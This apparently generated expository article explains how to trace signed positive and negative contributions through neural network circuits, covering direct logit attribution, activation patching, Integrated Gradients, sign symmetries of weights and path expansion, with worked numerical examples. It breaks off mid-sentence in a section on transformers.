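# Tracing Positive and Negative Contributions Through Neural Network Circuits

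## Features, weights, circuits and interventions

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights through many small corrections. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, and the people who build a network often know what it does but not how. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover this procedure. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand.

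Most of the arithmetic inside a neural network adds positive and negative terms, so we can ask of any output which parts raised it, which parts lowered it, and through what routes. Checking whether the answer identifies the cause takes separate work. A method can give every part a signed share, and the shares can add up to exactly the right total but still mispredict what happens when someone changes one of the parts.

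### Neurons, layers and logits

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns the sum z when it is positive and zero otherwise.

A ReLU neuron adds its weighted inputs and its bias, then outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This output is the neuron's activation. With two inputs, weights of +1 and −0.5, and no bias, inputs of 2 and 3 give an activation of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. If the second input rises to 6, the sum is −1 and the activation is 0. Raising that input further to 10 leaves the activation at 0. ReLU therefore works as a gate that passes on small changes in an input, in proportion to its weight, only when the sum is above zero.

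Neural networks arrange neurons in layers, and each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the connections between layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, in *Zoom In*. In their terms, borrowed from neuroscience, a positive weight excites the later neuron when the earlier one fires, and a negative weight inhibits it.

The final layer produces one raw score, a logit, for each possible output. In a language model the possible outputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

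p(w) = exp(logit of w) / sum over all tokens v of exp(logit of v)

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. Probability is also a poor measure of a component's effect, because softmax exponentiates the logits and the same change to a logit can therefore change the probability by very different amounts. If two possible answers have equal logits, each has a probability of 50%, and adding 2 to one logit raises that answer's probability to 88%. If that logit were already 4 higher than the other, the same addition would raise the probability from 98.2% to 99.8%. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer to a probability for measuring a component's effect.

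### The transformer as a running sum

Almost all language models that interpretability researchers study are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text into a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer usually has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that works on each position separately.

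Each part of a layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector instead of overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer adds its opposite. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. A few MLP neurons have output weights that point in nearly the opposite direction to their input weights, which suggests that they detect a pattern in the stream and subtract it.

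The sum matters because the last step, from stream to logits, is a matrix multiplication, and a matrix multiplication of a sum is the sum of the separate multiplications. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the result out in full. In words:

logit of w = (embedding · u) + sum over attention heads of (head output · u) + sum over MLP layers of (MLP output · u)

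Here u is token w's vector in the unembedding, the model's final matrix, and the dot is the dot product. Each term is a signed number. If one head's term for "Rome" is +2 and an MLP layer's term is −0.7, the head raised the logit for "Rome" and the MLP layer lowered it. Researchers call this method direct logit attribution.

Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer and again before the unembedding, by an amount that depends on the stream itself, so the decomposition is linear only if the analyst treats that amount as a constant. The terms also don't show how later components depend on earlier ones. A head whose own term is zero may still supply the input that a later MLP layer uses to compute a large term.

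### What an attention head does

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. At position i in the text, a head computes

output at i = sum over positions j up to i of a(i, j) × (x_j W_OV)

where x_j is the stream at position j, W_OV is a fixed matrix, and a(i, j) is the attention weight from i to j. The attention weights come from a second matrix, W_QK. The head scores each position j by x_i W_QK x_j, with a fixed scaling, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one.

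A head has two parts. The query-key part (W_QK) determines how much each earlier position counts, and the output-value part (W_OV) determines what the head copies from those positions and in what form. Since a softmax never returns a negative number, the query-key part can only scale what the head copies. For given vectors in the stream, the output-value part determines the sign of the head's term in the logit sum.

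Elhage and colleagues found an error in one-layer models that shows how a head's query-key and output-value parts work separately. Suppose a single head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The query-key part makes both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep". The output-value part raises the logits of "mind" and "bay" when the head attends to "keep". Neither part uses all three words at once, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

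The same paper proposes a way to study the two parts one at a time. The first run of the model records every attention weight, and the second run holds the weights at those recorded values. In a model with only attention layers, and if normalisation is ignored, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so each path from a token to a logit makes a definite positive or negative contribution. This method does not explain why the heads attended where they did.

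Each neuron in an MLP layer computes an activation from the residual stream, multiplies its own fixed output vector by that activation, and adds the result back to the stream. The layer's output is the sum of these scaled vectors, so direct logit attribution also works for individual neurons.

### Why single neurons mix meanings

Single neurons would be the natural units for a trace if each one stood for one thing, but only some do, or nearly do. Olah and colleagues give seven lines of evidence that certain InceptionV1 neurons detect curves at particular angles. They also describe a neuron in the same network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, with no visible property in common. They call such neurons polysemantic. A positive weight out of that neuron raises the next neuron's activation for both cats and cars, so the weight doesn't distinguish the two influences.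 If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations, a particular combination of neurons that acts as one variable in the computation. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more at nearly right angles. *Zoom In* describes a layer of InceptionV1 with a neuron that responds to cars. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can tell them apart. Superposition would clearly be useful in transformers. Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway through a 50-layer model, the MLP neurons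 in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about 100 to 1.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced the effect in small ReLU networks with synthetic data. One network had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, it stored more of them, in directions that were not all at right angles. This overlap causes interference, in which one active feature makes others appear slightly active, and the network needs a nonlinearity such as ReLU to filter it out. Some of the weights in a network with superposition therefore manage interference, and their signs need not reflect any relation between the concepts involved.

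To separate the features, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes a layer's activation vector, expands it into a much longer list of units, and rebuilds the original vector from them. A penalty during training keeps all but a few units at zero on any one input. Many of the units respond to something a person can name, and researchers use these units, instead of neurons, as the features in their analysis.

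A transcoder has a similar design and a different target. It receives the input of an MLP layer and learns to reproduce that layer's output, again with few active units:

feature activations = gate(W_enc × MLP input)

estimated MLP output = W_dec × feature activations

Training reduces the squared error of the estimate plus the sparsity penalty. A sparse autoencoder describes the contents of a layer's state, whereas a transcoder approximates the MLP's computation, including its nonlinearity. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders because, once attention weights and normalisation are fixed for a given prompt, one transcoder feature's direct influence on another's input is linear and has a clear sign. Its replacement model for the original network is built with a cross-layer variant, whose features write to several later layers. Both kinds of dictionary only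 approximate the network, and Ameisen and colleagues call current sparse coding methods an imperfect way of identifying features.

### Two uses of the word "circuit"

A network can be treated as a graph whose nodes are features and whose edges are weights. Olah and colleagues introduced the term "circuit" for a piece of that graph, meaning a set of features and the weighted connections between them in the original network. For example, their car detector receives positive weights from wheel features at the bottom of its field of view and from window features at the top.

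The word "circuit" has since come to be used more loosely. In work on language models, the nodes are often whole attention heads or MLP layers, and Ferrando and colleagues describe a circuit as a subset of the model's components that interact to solve a task. Authors also disagree about size. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define circuits as the minimal subgraphs responsible for a task, while Heimersheim and Nanda say that they and much of the literature typically don't claim to have found the smallest one. The looser usage is a problem for signed tracing. A circuit meant as a mechanism has to include its edges, because a list of important heads doesn't show whether a head promoted the answer directly or by suppressing a component that opposed it.

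### Ablation and activation patching

Everything so far describes a network as it runs. Interventions change it and measure what follows.

The oldest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's activation and runs the rest of the network again. A made-up circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda illustrates this. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". Setting that neuron's output to zero lowers the logit by the amount the neuron was adding.

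Zero is an arbitrary choice, though. If a neuron's activation stays near 5 on all ordinary text, later layers may depend on that constant, and zeroing it disturbs them for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Mean ablation, which substitutes the neuron's average over a dataset, is somewhat better motivated. Both kinds of ablation remove everything an activation encodes at once. In the middle of "The Colosseum is in", that may include the fact that the text is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum.

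Activation patching replaces the activation with its value from another input. To find where a model handles the landmark, an experimenter

1. runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations;
2. runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites one activation, say the output of one MLP layer, with the saved value;
3. compares the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" with those of an ordinary run on the Colosseum prompt.

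Suppose "Rome" leads "Paris" by 4 in the ordinary run and by 1 after the patch. Swapping that layer's output then changed the difference by −3. The experimenter repeats the procedure for every layer of interest. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects, was designed to reduce this computation. The choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would show where the model keeps track of the language. Components that respond the same way to both prompts show no effect, however much they matter to the answer.

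If patching an activation leaves the output unchanged, the patched component may still be part of the mechanism. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper that adapts these techniques for non-experts, gives the usual reading that a shift toward the source prompt's answer shows the activation was causally sufficient for that answer in the new context, while no change shows that the relevant information lay elsewhere. The second inference is too strong. In the Nobel circuit, patching only the head's output from "Nobel Peace" into a prompt of random words does not recover "Prize", because the neuron also requires "Peace", even though the head is part of the mechanism. Patching from random words into "Nobel Peace" does reveal the head's role, because corrupting either input breaks the completion. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction denoising, which tests what is sufficient to restore a behaviour,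 and the second noising, which tests what is necessary to maintain it.

Some networks also compensate for the disruption of an important head by using backup heads that did little before. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup restored about 70% of what the lost component had added. A head with a direct contribution of +1 to a logit would then show an ablation effect of only −0.3. Both numbers are correct. The direct contribution measures what the head adds to the logit in the undisturbed run, while the ablation effect also includes the backup heads' response.

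Ordinary patching also doesn't show which route an effect takes, because the change spreads through every later component. Component A might affect the output only through component B, or it might affect the output directly while B, which also takes A as input, boosts or partly cancels the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that these two arrangements look identical when the experimenter patches whole components. Experimenters can distinguish them with path patching, which sends the replaced value to only one chosen later component and gives the others the original.

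## The sign of a weight, of a contribution and of a causal effect

To say that one unit "inhibits" another can mean three things. It can mean that the weight between them is negative. Training sets that number once, and it is the same on every input. It can mean that the first unit's contribution, its share of the second unit's value on one input, is negative. In the simplest case

contribution = (activation − baseline) × w

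where w is the weight and the baseline is the activation that counts as the source being absent. If nonlinear layers lie between the source and the target, the gradient (the rate at which the target changes as the source rises slightly) takes the place of w. Or it can mean that the first unit has a negative causal effect: someone sets it to another value, runs the rest of the network again, and records how the target changes.

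If a weight is −3 and the activation is 2, the contribution is 2 × (−3) = −6 against a baseline of 0 and (2 − 5) × (−3) = +9 against a baseline of 5. Both values are correct for their baselines. If the unit's activation is normally 5, then on this input it lowers the target less than usual, leaving it 9 higher than it would otherwise be. Setting the unit to 0 raises the target by 6, and setting it to 5 lowers the target by 9, which is consistent with both contributions. In a linear network, moving a source to its baseline changes the target by minus the contribution, so a positive contribution predicts a negative ablation effect.

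### Baselines and Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify using a baseline by observing that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with a case where the cause was absent. They suggest a black image as the baseline for image networks and a zero embedding for text models.

Their method, Integrated Gradients, also repairs a failure of the plain gradient. Consider f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so activation times gradient gives x no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

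attribution of input i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂F/∂x_i along the line

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. With several inputs, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

Completeness does not determine how the total is divided among the inputs. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients credits the whole change to x₁. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could move from baseline to final value, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference between the two is somewhat subjective. They argued that other properties single out Integrated Gradients, but later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, as *Four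 Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes. That paper offers other sets of axioms that do single out the method.

A baseline of zero can also represent different inputs in different encodings. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that classify handwritten digits identically, one reading pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 and the other on a scale from −1 to 0. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the two networks different attributions, because zero is black on the first scale and white on the second. With a black image as the baseline, the attributions are the same. A pixel of 0.4 with a weight of 2 contributes +0.8 on the first scale. On the second, the same pixel is −0.6 and contributes −1.2, and the network's bias makes up the difference. The analyst therefore has to choose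 a state, such as a black image, and then find the number that represents it.

### When a contribution and a causal effect disagree

Even with a fixed baseline, the sign of a contribution does not predict the effect of every intervention. Let f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 2). This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 2, then falls to 0 at x = 4. Its value at x = 3 is 1, so the contribution of x relative to a baseline of 0 is +1. But the gradient at x = 3 is −1, so a small increase in x lowers the output, and raising x to 4 lowers it by 1. Activation times gradient gives −3.

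Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. An analyst may want to use the attributions alone to tell whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases near the current input. For model classes about as rich as ordinary neural networks, no rule for doing this is guaranteed to beat random guessing. An attribution depends on how the model behaves all the way out to the baseline, which need not resemble how it behaves near the input, so two models can give a feature the same attribution even if increasing it slightly raises the output of one and lowers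 the output of the other.

The guarantee fails in the worst case over models, which does not imply that attributions mislead on a typical trained network. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend evaluating the model repeatedly at the changed values, which amounts to intervening. Their results concern input features, but the same difficulty arises when an analyst treats a hidden layer as the input to the rest of the network.

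The sign of a patching effect can also depend on the baseline, that is, on how the experimenter corrupted the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". They corrupted the second "John" by either replacing it with "Mary" or adding random noise to its embedding, then restored the original output of one attention head at a time. Earlier work had found that one early head, which detects repeated names, helps with the task. Restoring this head seemed to hurt performance after the noise but not after the replacement. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupted the head's normal operation, since its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

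### Total, direct and indirect effects

The total effect of changing a component is the change in the output when all later components can respond. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for damage, divides it into a direct effect, which travels only along the direct connection from the component to the output, and an indirect effect, which travels along every other route. In a transformer, the direct connection is the residual stream. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the direct effect by exchanging the component's output in the stream just before the final normalisation, where no later layer can react. It then subtracts the direct effect from the total to get the indirect effect.

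A component's direct effect and its total effect can have opposite signs. Suppose a head adds 2 to a logit and also activates an MLP neuron that subtracts 3 from it. The head's direct effect is +2, its indirect effect is −3 and its total effect is −1. Removing the head raises the logit by 1, although the head's own term in the logit sum is positive. If the neuron subtracted 2 instead, the total effect would be zero, and any method that estimates only total effects would miss the head. Backup heads also produce direct and indirect effects with opposite signs. Removing a helpful head has a negative direct effect, and the backup heads' response is a positive indirect effect.

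*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) also uses the terms "direct effect" and "indirect effect", which go back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but it draws the line between them differently. The experimenter edits the text and treats a component as a mediator between the text and the output. The indirect effect is everything that passes through that component, including what it writes directly to the logits. A head's write to the logits is therefore part of the direct effect when the experimenter patches the head, but part of the indirect effect when the experimenter edits the prompt and treats the head as a mediator.

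When a component interacts with a mediator, the sign of the component's direct effect can also depend on where the mediator is held. Suppose that switching on component A also switches on mediator M. The output is 0 with both off, 2 with only A on, 1 with only M on, and 0 with both on. The total effect of A is 0, but its direct effect is +2 if the experimenter holds M off and −1 if the experimenter holds M on.

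*Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) gives a pairing that always adds up:

total effect = total direct effect + pure indirect effect

The total direct effect is A's effect when the mediator is held at the value it takes after the intervention, which is −1 here. The pure indirect effect is the effect of changing only the mediator while A stays off, which is +1. Pearl's natural direct effect is A's effect when the mediator is held at its original value, which is +2. The natural direct effect and the pure indirect effect sum to 3, although A's total effect is 0. Researchers who report the sign of a direct effect should therefore state the value at which they held the mediator.

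### Logits, probabilities and logit differences

The sign of a contribution can also depend on which output quantity is measured. For example, if a model has only two possible outputs, both with logits of 0, each has a probability of 0.50. If a component then adds 2 to the target's logit and 3 to its rival's, the target's logit rises but its probability falls to 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27. Direct logit attribution on the target alone would list this component as promoting the answer. The logit difference, target minus rival, falls from 0 to −1, so its change has the same sign as the change in probability. These signs always match when there are only two outputs, because the target's probability depends only on the logit difference and rises with it.

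A logit difference cancels any amount added equally to both logits. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily if the amount varies with the input. The training loss therefore does not determine the sign of a single logit's gradient. Zhang and Nanda give the example of a head that raises the logits of all names. This head helps the model produce a name but not choose between "Mary" and "John", so its effect does not appear in the difference between those two logits.

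Another weakness of probability is that it cannot fall below zero. In the task with the two names, two known heads lower the correct name's score. After Zhang and Nanda swapped the second name, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. One of the two heads produced a change of −0.022 and missed their detection threshold of about −0.027. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005, and they detected neither head using probability but still detected both using the logit difference.

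The logit difference can also mislead, because it compares the target with only one rival. If three outputs each have a logit of 0 and a component adds 1 to the target, nothing to the chosen rival and 3 to the third output, the logit difference rises by 1 but the target's probability drops from 0.33 to 0.11. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, uses logits to find components that demote an answer and probabilities to compare the answer with the whole vocabulary. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning* compares the change in the correct answer's logit with the average change over all four options, so it also counts components that work by lowering the logits of wrong answers.

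### When a single connection has no meaningful sign

A hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights do not always have signs that the network's behaviour determines. Many networks use tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, in place of ReLU. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z),

a × tanh(wx + b) = (−a) × tanh(−wx − b)

where w is the incoming weight, b the bias and a the outgoing weight. Reversing the signs of all three leaves the output unchanged on every input. A unit with w = +2 and a = −1.5 does exactly the same work as one with w = −2 and a = +1.5. In the first version the input excites the unit and the unit inhibits the output, and in the second version the two roles are exchanged. The product along the path is −3 in both. The unit's contribution also survives, because the activation and the outgoing weight change sign together.

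In *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026) study networks with one hidden tanh layer and no redundant units, where the only weight changes that preserve the function are sign flips and reorderings of the units. Bioli and colleagues show that, with a single input and a single output, the functions computed by n units fall into n + 1 separate families, sorted by how many units have a positive product of input and output weights (w × a). No continuous change connects two families, because a product can change sign only by passing through zero, where the unit becomes redundant. With more inputs or outputs, the families join, because a vector of weights can rotate to its opposite without passing through zero.

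The flip also works in deep tanh networks. *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) describes Charles Fefferman's theorem that two deep tanh networks with the same behaviour can differ only by such flips and reorderings. Among other conditions, the theorem requires nonzero biases and full connectivity, which many practical networks do not have.

The flip can also work for a unit whose activation is never negative. The logistic sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), always lies between 0 and 1, and σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). Reversing the signs of a sigmoid unit's weights therefore preserves the function if a constant is added to the output's bias. With an outgoing weight of 1 and z = 0, the unit contributes +0.5 before the flip and −0.5 after it, measured against a baseline of zero. If the baseline is instead the unit's activation on another input, the contribution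 is the same before and after the flip.

For a single ReLU unit, ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) holds only when c is not negative. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) accordingly lists two elementary changes that preserve the function: reordering the units of a layer, and multiplying a unit's outgoing weights by a strictly positive number while dividing its incoming weights by the same number. This rescaling can make a single weight arbitrarily large or small but cannot change its sign.

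Groups of ReLU units can break this rule, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) sets out in a catalogue of symmetries. The exception depends on the identity ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z. For example, three units might receive x, y and −(x + y), each with an outgoing weight of +1. Reversing the signs of all their incoming weights changes the output by x + y − (x + y), which is zero. With x = 1 and y = 2, the activations are 1, 2 and 0 before the reversal and 0, 0 and 3 after it. The output is 3 both times, but every path product has changed sign, and the output now comes from the third unit instead of the first two. This requires an exact relation between the weights of several units, which an ordinary trained network is unlikely to satisfy.

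### Directions in the residual stream

The coordinates of the residual stream can be changed even more freely, because layers read the stream through matrices and no nonlinearity acts on the coordinates one at a time. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the stream therefore has no privileged set of axes. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives the algebra. If we rotate the stream vector h to hQ and replace each matrix W that reads it with QᵀW, the product hQQᵀW equals hW, so every later computation receives the same numbers. The paper confirms this numerically to about one part in 10¹⁴.

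Normalisation is the only obstacle to rotation symmetry. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisation methods, notes that RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, commutes with rotation, so the symmetry is exact if the same rotation is applied to the embedding, every layer and the unembedding. In practice, some axes do become special. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) mentions normalisation with a separate scale for each coordinate, and an effect that earlier work attributes to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which updates each axis individually.

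Flipping the sign of one coordinate of the residual stream, along with the weights that read or write it, also leaves the network's function unchanged. A negative weight into coordinate 200 therefore does not show that a component suppresses anything. The meaningful quantity is the dot product between the vector one component writes and the vector a later component reads, because a rotation turns both vectors together and preserves their dot product.

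The sign of a connection to a feature also depends on which way the feature's direction points. If a statistical method returns a direction d for a concept, −d describes the same line, but using −d instead reverses the sign of every connection to the feature. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders avoid this ambiguity when their activations cannot be negative, because "more active" then has only one meaning.

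*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) shows that a direction's sign does not reliably carry over between models. It compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, and found that their residual streams differed by what looked like a random rotation. It also tested steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. When these vectors were moved from one trained model to another, some worked, some worked partly and some had the opposite effect.

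### Contributions inside an image network

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (ICLR 2026), Melander, Alaoui and colleagues used their method, CODEC, to measure signed contributions on a large scale. They applied it mainly to ResNet-50, an image classifier whose hidden layers consist of channels. Each channel applies the same weights at every position in the image and produces a map of activations.

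For each of the 50,000 validation images in the ImageNet collection, Melander and colleagues traced contributions to the top logit, the score of the class that the network ranked highest. They extended Integrated Gradients to hidden units by moving the input from the baseline to the image in 10 steps:

contribution of unit j = sum over steps of (gradient of the target with respect to unit j) × (change in unit j during the step)

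If the gradient stays constant along the way, this reduces to activation minus baseline, times the gradient.

ReLU keeps the activations at zero or above, but the contributions take both signs, so a strongly active unit can lower the top logit. Melander and colleagues summed each channel's positive and negative contributions separately across positions. In early layers the two totals were highly correlated, so a channel with large positive contributions usually had large negative ones too. The correlation weakened with depth, and each channel's contributions became more concentrated in a single sign. They suggest this may be because edges and textures at neighbouring positions carry overlapping information, which early channels remove by contributing with both signs.

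They caution that the sign of a contribution reflects "the net impact on network output, not the polarity of synaptic weights". A channel whose outgoing weights are all negative can make a positive contribution by inhibiting a later unit that would have lowered the logit. So the weaker correlation in deep layers is not evidence that training sorted the weights there by sign.

Melander and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions to test whether they identify channels that the network relies on. Each of the autoencoder's units, which they call modes, represents a group of channels that tend to contribute together. For each class, they found the most closely correlated mode. In one experiment they ablated the channels with the largest weights in that mode, and in another they kept those channels and ablated the rest. Ablating 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes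 that best matched the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the channels for a chosen class produced networks that could classify only that class. Over the classes they sampled, they could remove a class by ablating fewer channels when they built the modes from contributions than when they built them from activations.

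The contrast was sharper in ViT-B, a vision transformer. When Melander and colleagues selected residual-stream dimensions by activation in the deeper half of the model, ablating them hurt unrelated classes more than the intended one. They take this to mean that some of the dimensions that best represent a class lower its score in the output. Ablating dimensions selected by contribution hurt the intended class more than unrelated ones.

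The modes in these experiments used only positive contributions, so the results support the claim that positive contributions pick out channels a class depends on. Melander and colleagues left negative contributions in the modes to future work, and did not check whether removing a channel with a negative contribution raises the logit. Using a single logit is also a weakness, because a channel that raises every class would appear to favour the top one. The ablations did little damage to other classes, which suggests that the selected channels were more specific than that. Melander and colleagues also computed contributions to the difference between the top two logits and found them similarly sparse, but this does not show that each channel's contribution has the same sign under both measures.

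## Following signed paths: products, sums and cancellation

One unit can affect an output by several routes, raising it along some and lowering it along others. The channel contributions that Melander and colleagues computed add up the effects of all these routes. An analyst can separate the routes by multiplying the network out into paths.

### From gates to paths

On any one input, a ReLU unit's gate multiplies its summed input by 1 or 0:

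ReLU(z) = g × z, where g = 1 if z > 0 and g = 0 otherwise

To freeze the gates, the analyst runs the network once, records every g, and treats the recorded values as constants. Every layer is then linear. For a network with one hidden layer and no bias on the output,

y = sum over j of v_j × g_j × (sum over i of w_ij × x_i + b_j)

where x_i is an input, w_ij is the weight from that input to hidden unit j, b_j is the unit's bias and v_j is its outgoing weight. Multiplying out the bracket gives

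y = sum over i and j of (x_i × w_ij × g_j × v_j) + sum over j of (b_j × g_j × v_j)

Each term in the first sum follows one path from an input through a hidden unit to the output. In a deeper network, the same substitution works layer by layer, and each path's term gains one weight and one gate per layer. A closed gate anywhere on a path makes that path's term zero. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020) states the general result for networks without biases. The output is the sum, over all paths whose gates are all open, of the input value times the product of the weights along the path.

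The second sum contains the bias paths. A bias acts like an extra input with a constant value, so each bias path runs from the bias's unit to the output. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) writes out these terms alongside the ordinary ones.

A path that starts from a positive value contributes negatively if it contains an odd number of negative weights and positively if it contains an even number. Two negative weights in a row therefore give a positive contribution, because the first unit suppresses a second unit that would have lowered the output.

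### A network with three paths

A small network shows all of this with whole numbers. It has one input, two hidden units and no biases:

a = ReLU(2x)

b = ReLU(3x − a)

y = 4a − 2b

With x = 1, the activations are a = 2 and b = ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, and the output is y = 8 − 2 = 6. Both gates are open, so three paths are active:

- x → a → y contributes 1 × 2 × 4 = +8
- x → b → y contributes 1 × 3 × (−2) = −6
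- x → a → b → y contributes 1 × 2 × (−1) × (−2) = +4

The positive paths total +12 and the negative path contributes −6. These two numbers are the gross flow. Their sum, +6, is the net flow, which equals the output.

Ablation confirms the totals for each unit. Setting a to 0 raises b to 3 and lowers y by 12, to −6. In the expansion, the two paths through a contribute 8 + 4 = +12, which matches the drop. Setting b to 0 raises y by 2, to 8. The paths through b contribute −6 + 4 = −2, so b's total contribution is negative even though one of its two paths is positive.

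The contributions of a and b add up to 10, but the output is 6, because the path x → a → b → y passes through both units and is counted twice. Unit contributions add up to the output only if every path passes through exactly one of the units. The ablation effects do not add up either, since setting the units to 0 separately changes the output by −12 and +2, a sum of −10, while setting both to 0 together changes it by −6.

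Adding up paths avoids this double counting, even when the paths share a connection. Two of the paths here begin with x → a, and 2 × 4 + 2 × 2 equals 2 × (4 + 2). *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a paper on transformers, uses this property to argue against measuring signed influence by maximum flow, a method that other researchers had applied to attention. Maximum flow treats each connection as a pipe, whose capacity cannot be negative, and scores a route by its narrowest pipe. It therefore measures how much could pass along the route rather than how much arrives, which is given by the product of the weights.

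### Wright's path analysis

The rule of multiplying along each path and adding across paths is about a century old. In *The Method of Path Coefficients*, the geneticist Sewall Wright (1934) traced it to his own work of 1918. He wanted to relate correlations between measured quantities to the causal relations among them.

In *Statistical Methods in Biology*, Wright draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, measures every variable in units of its standard deviation, and gives each arrow a signed number called a path coefficient. To get the correlation between two variables, he multiplies the coefficients along each path that connects them and adds the products. In one example, adopted children's test scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the quality of the home and 0.23 with the adoptive parents' scores. If the parents' scores are related to the child's only through the home, 0.23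 must be 0.29 times the correlation between the parents' scores and the home. That correlation is then 0.79, close to the 0.86 measured in a comparison group of families raising their own children.

Wright also used these data to show that a coefficient's sign can mislead when nobody has specified the paths. An ordinary regression gave the home a coefficient of +0.35 for the adopted children and −0.13 for the comparison group. He argued that these coefficients were useful for prediction but had no biological interpretation, and that the contradiction disappeared once the diagram accounted for heredity.

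Wright had to infer his coefficients from correlations, and he warned that a diagram often has more unknown coefficients than the data can determine. In a neural network, all the weights are known. Wright's paths can also connect two variables through a common cause, running backwards along one arrow and forwards along another, while the paths in a network expansion only run forwards. But his coefficients describe a whole population, while the expansion with frozen gates describes one input.

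### Path expansion in transformers

Elhage and colleagues applied the same algebra to transformers that have attention layers but no MLPs. Once the attention weights are constants, each layer multiplies the residual stream by 1 + H, where the 1 stands for the stream passing straight through and H is the sum of the layer's heads. Two layers give

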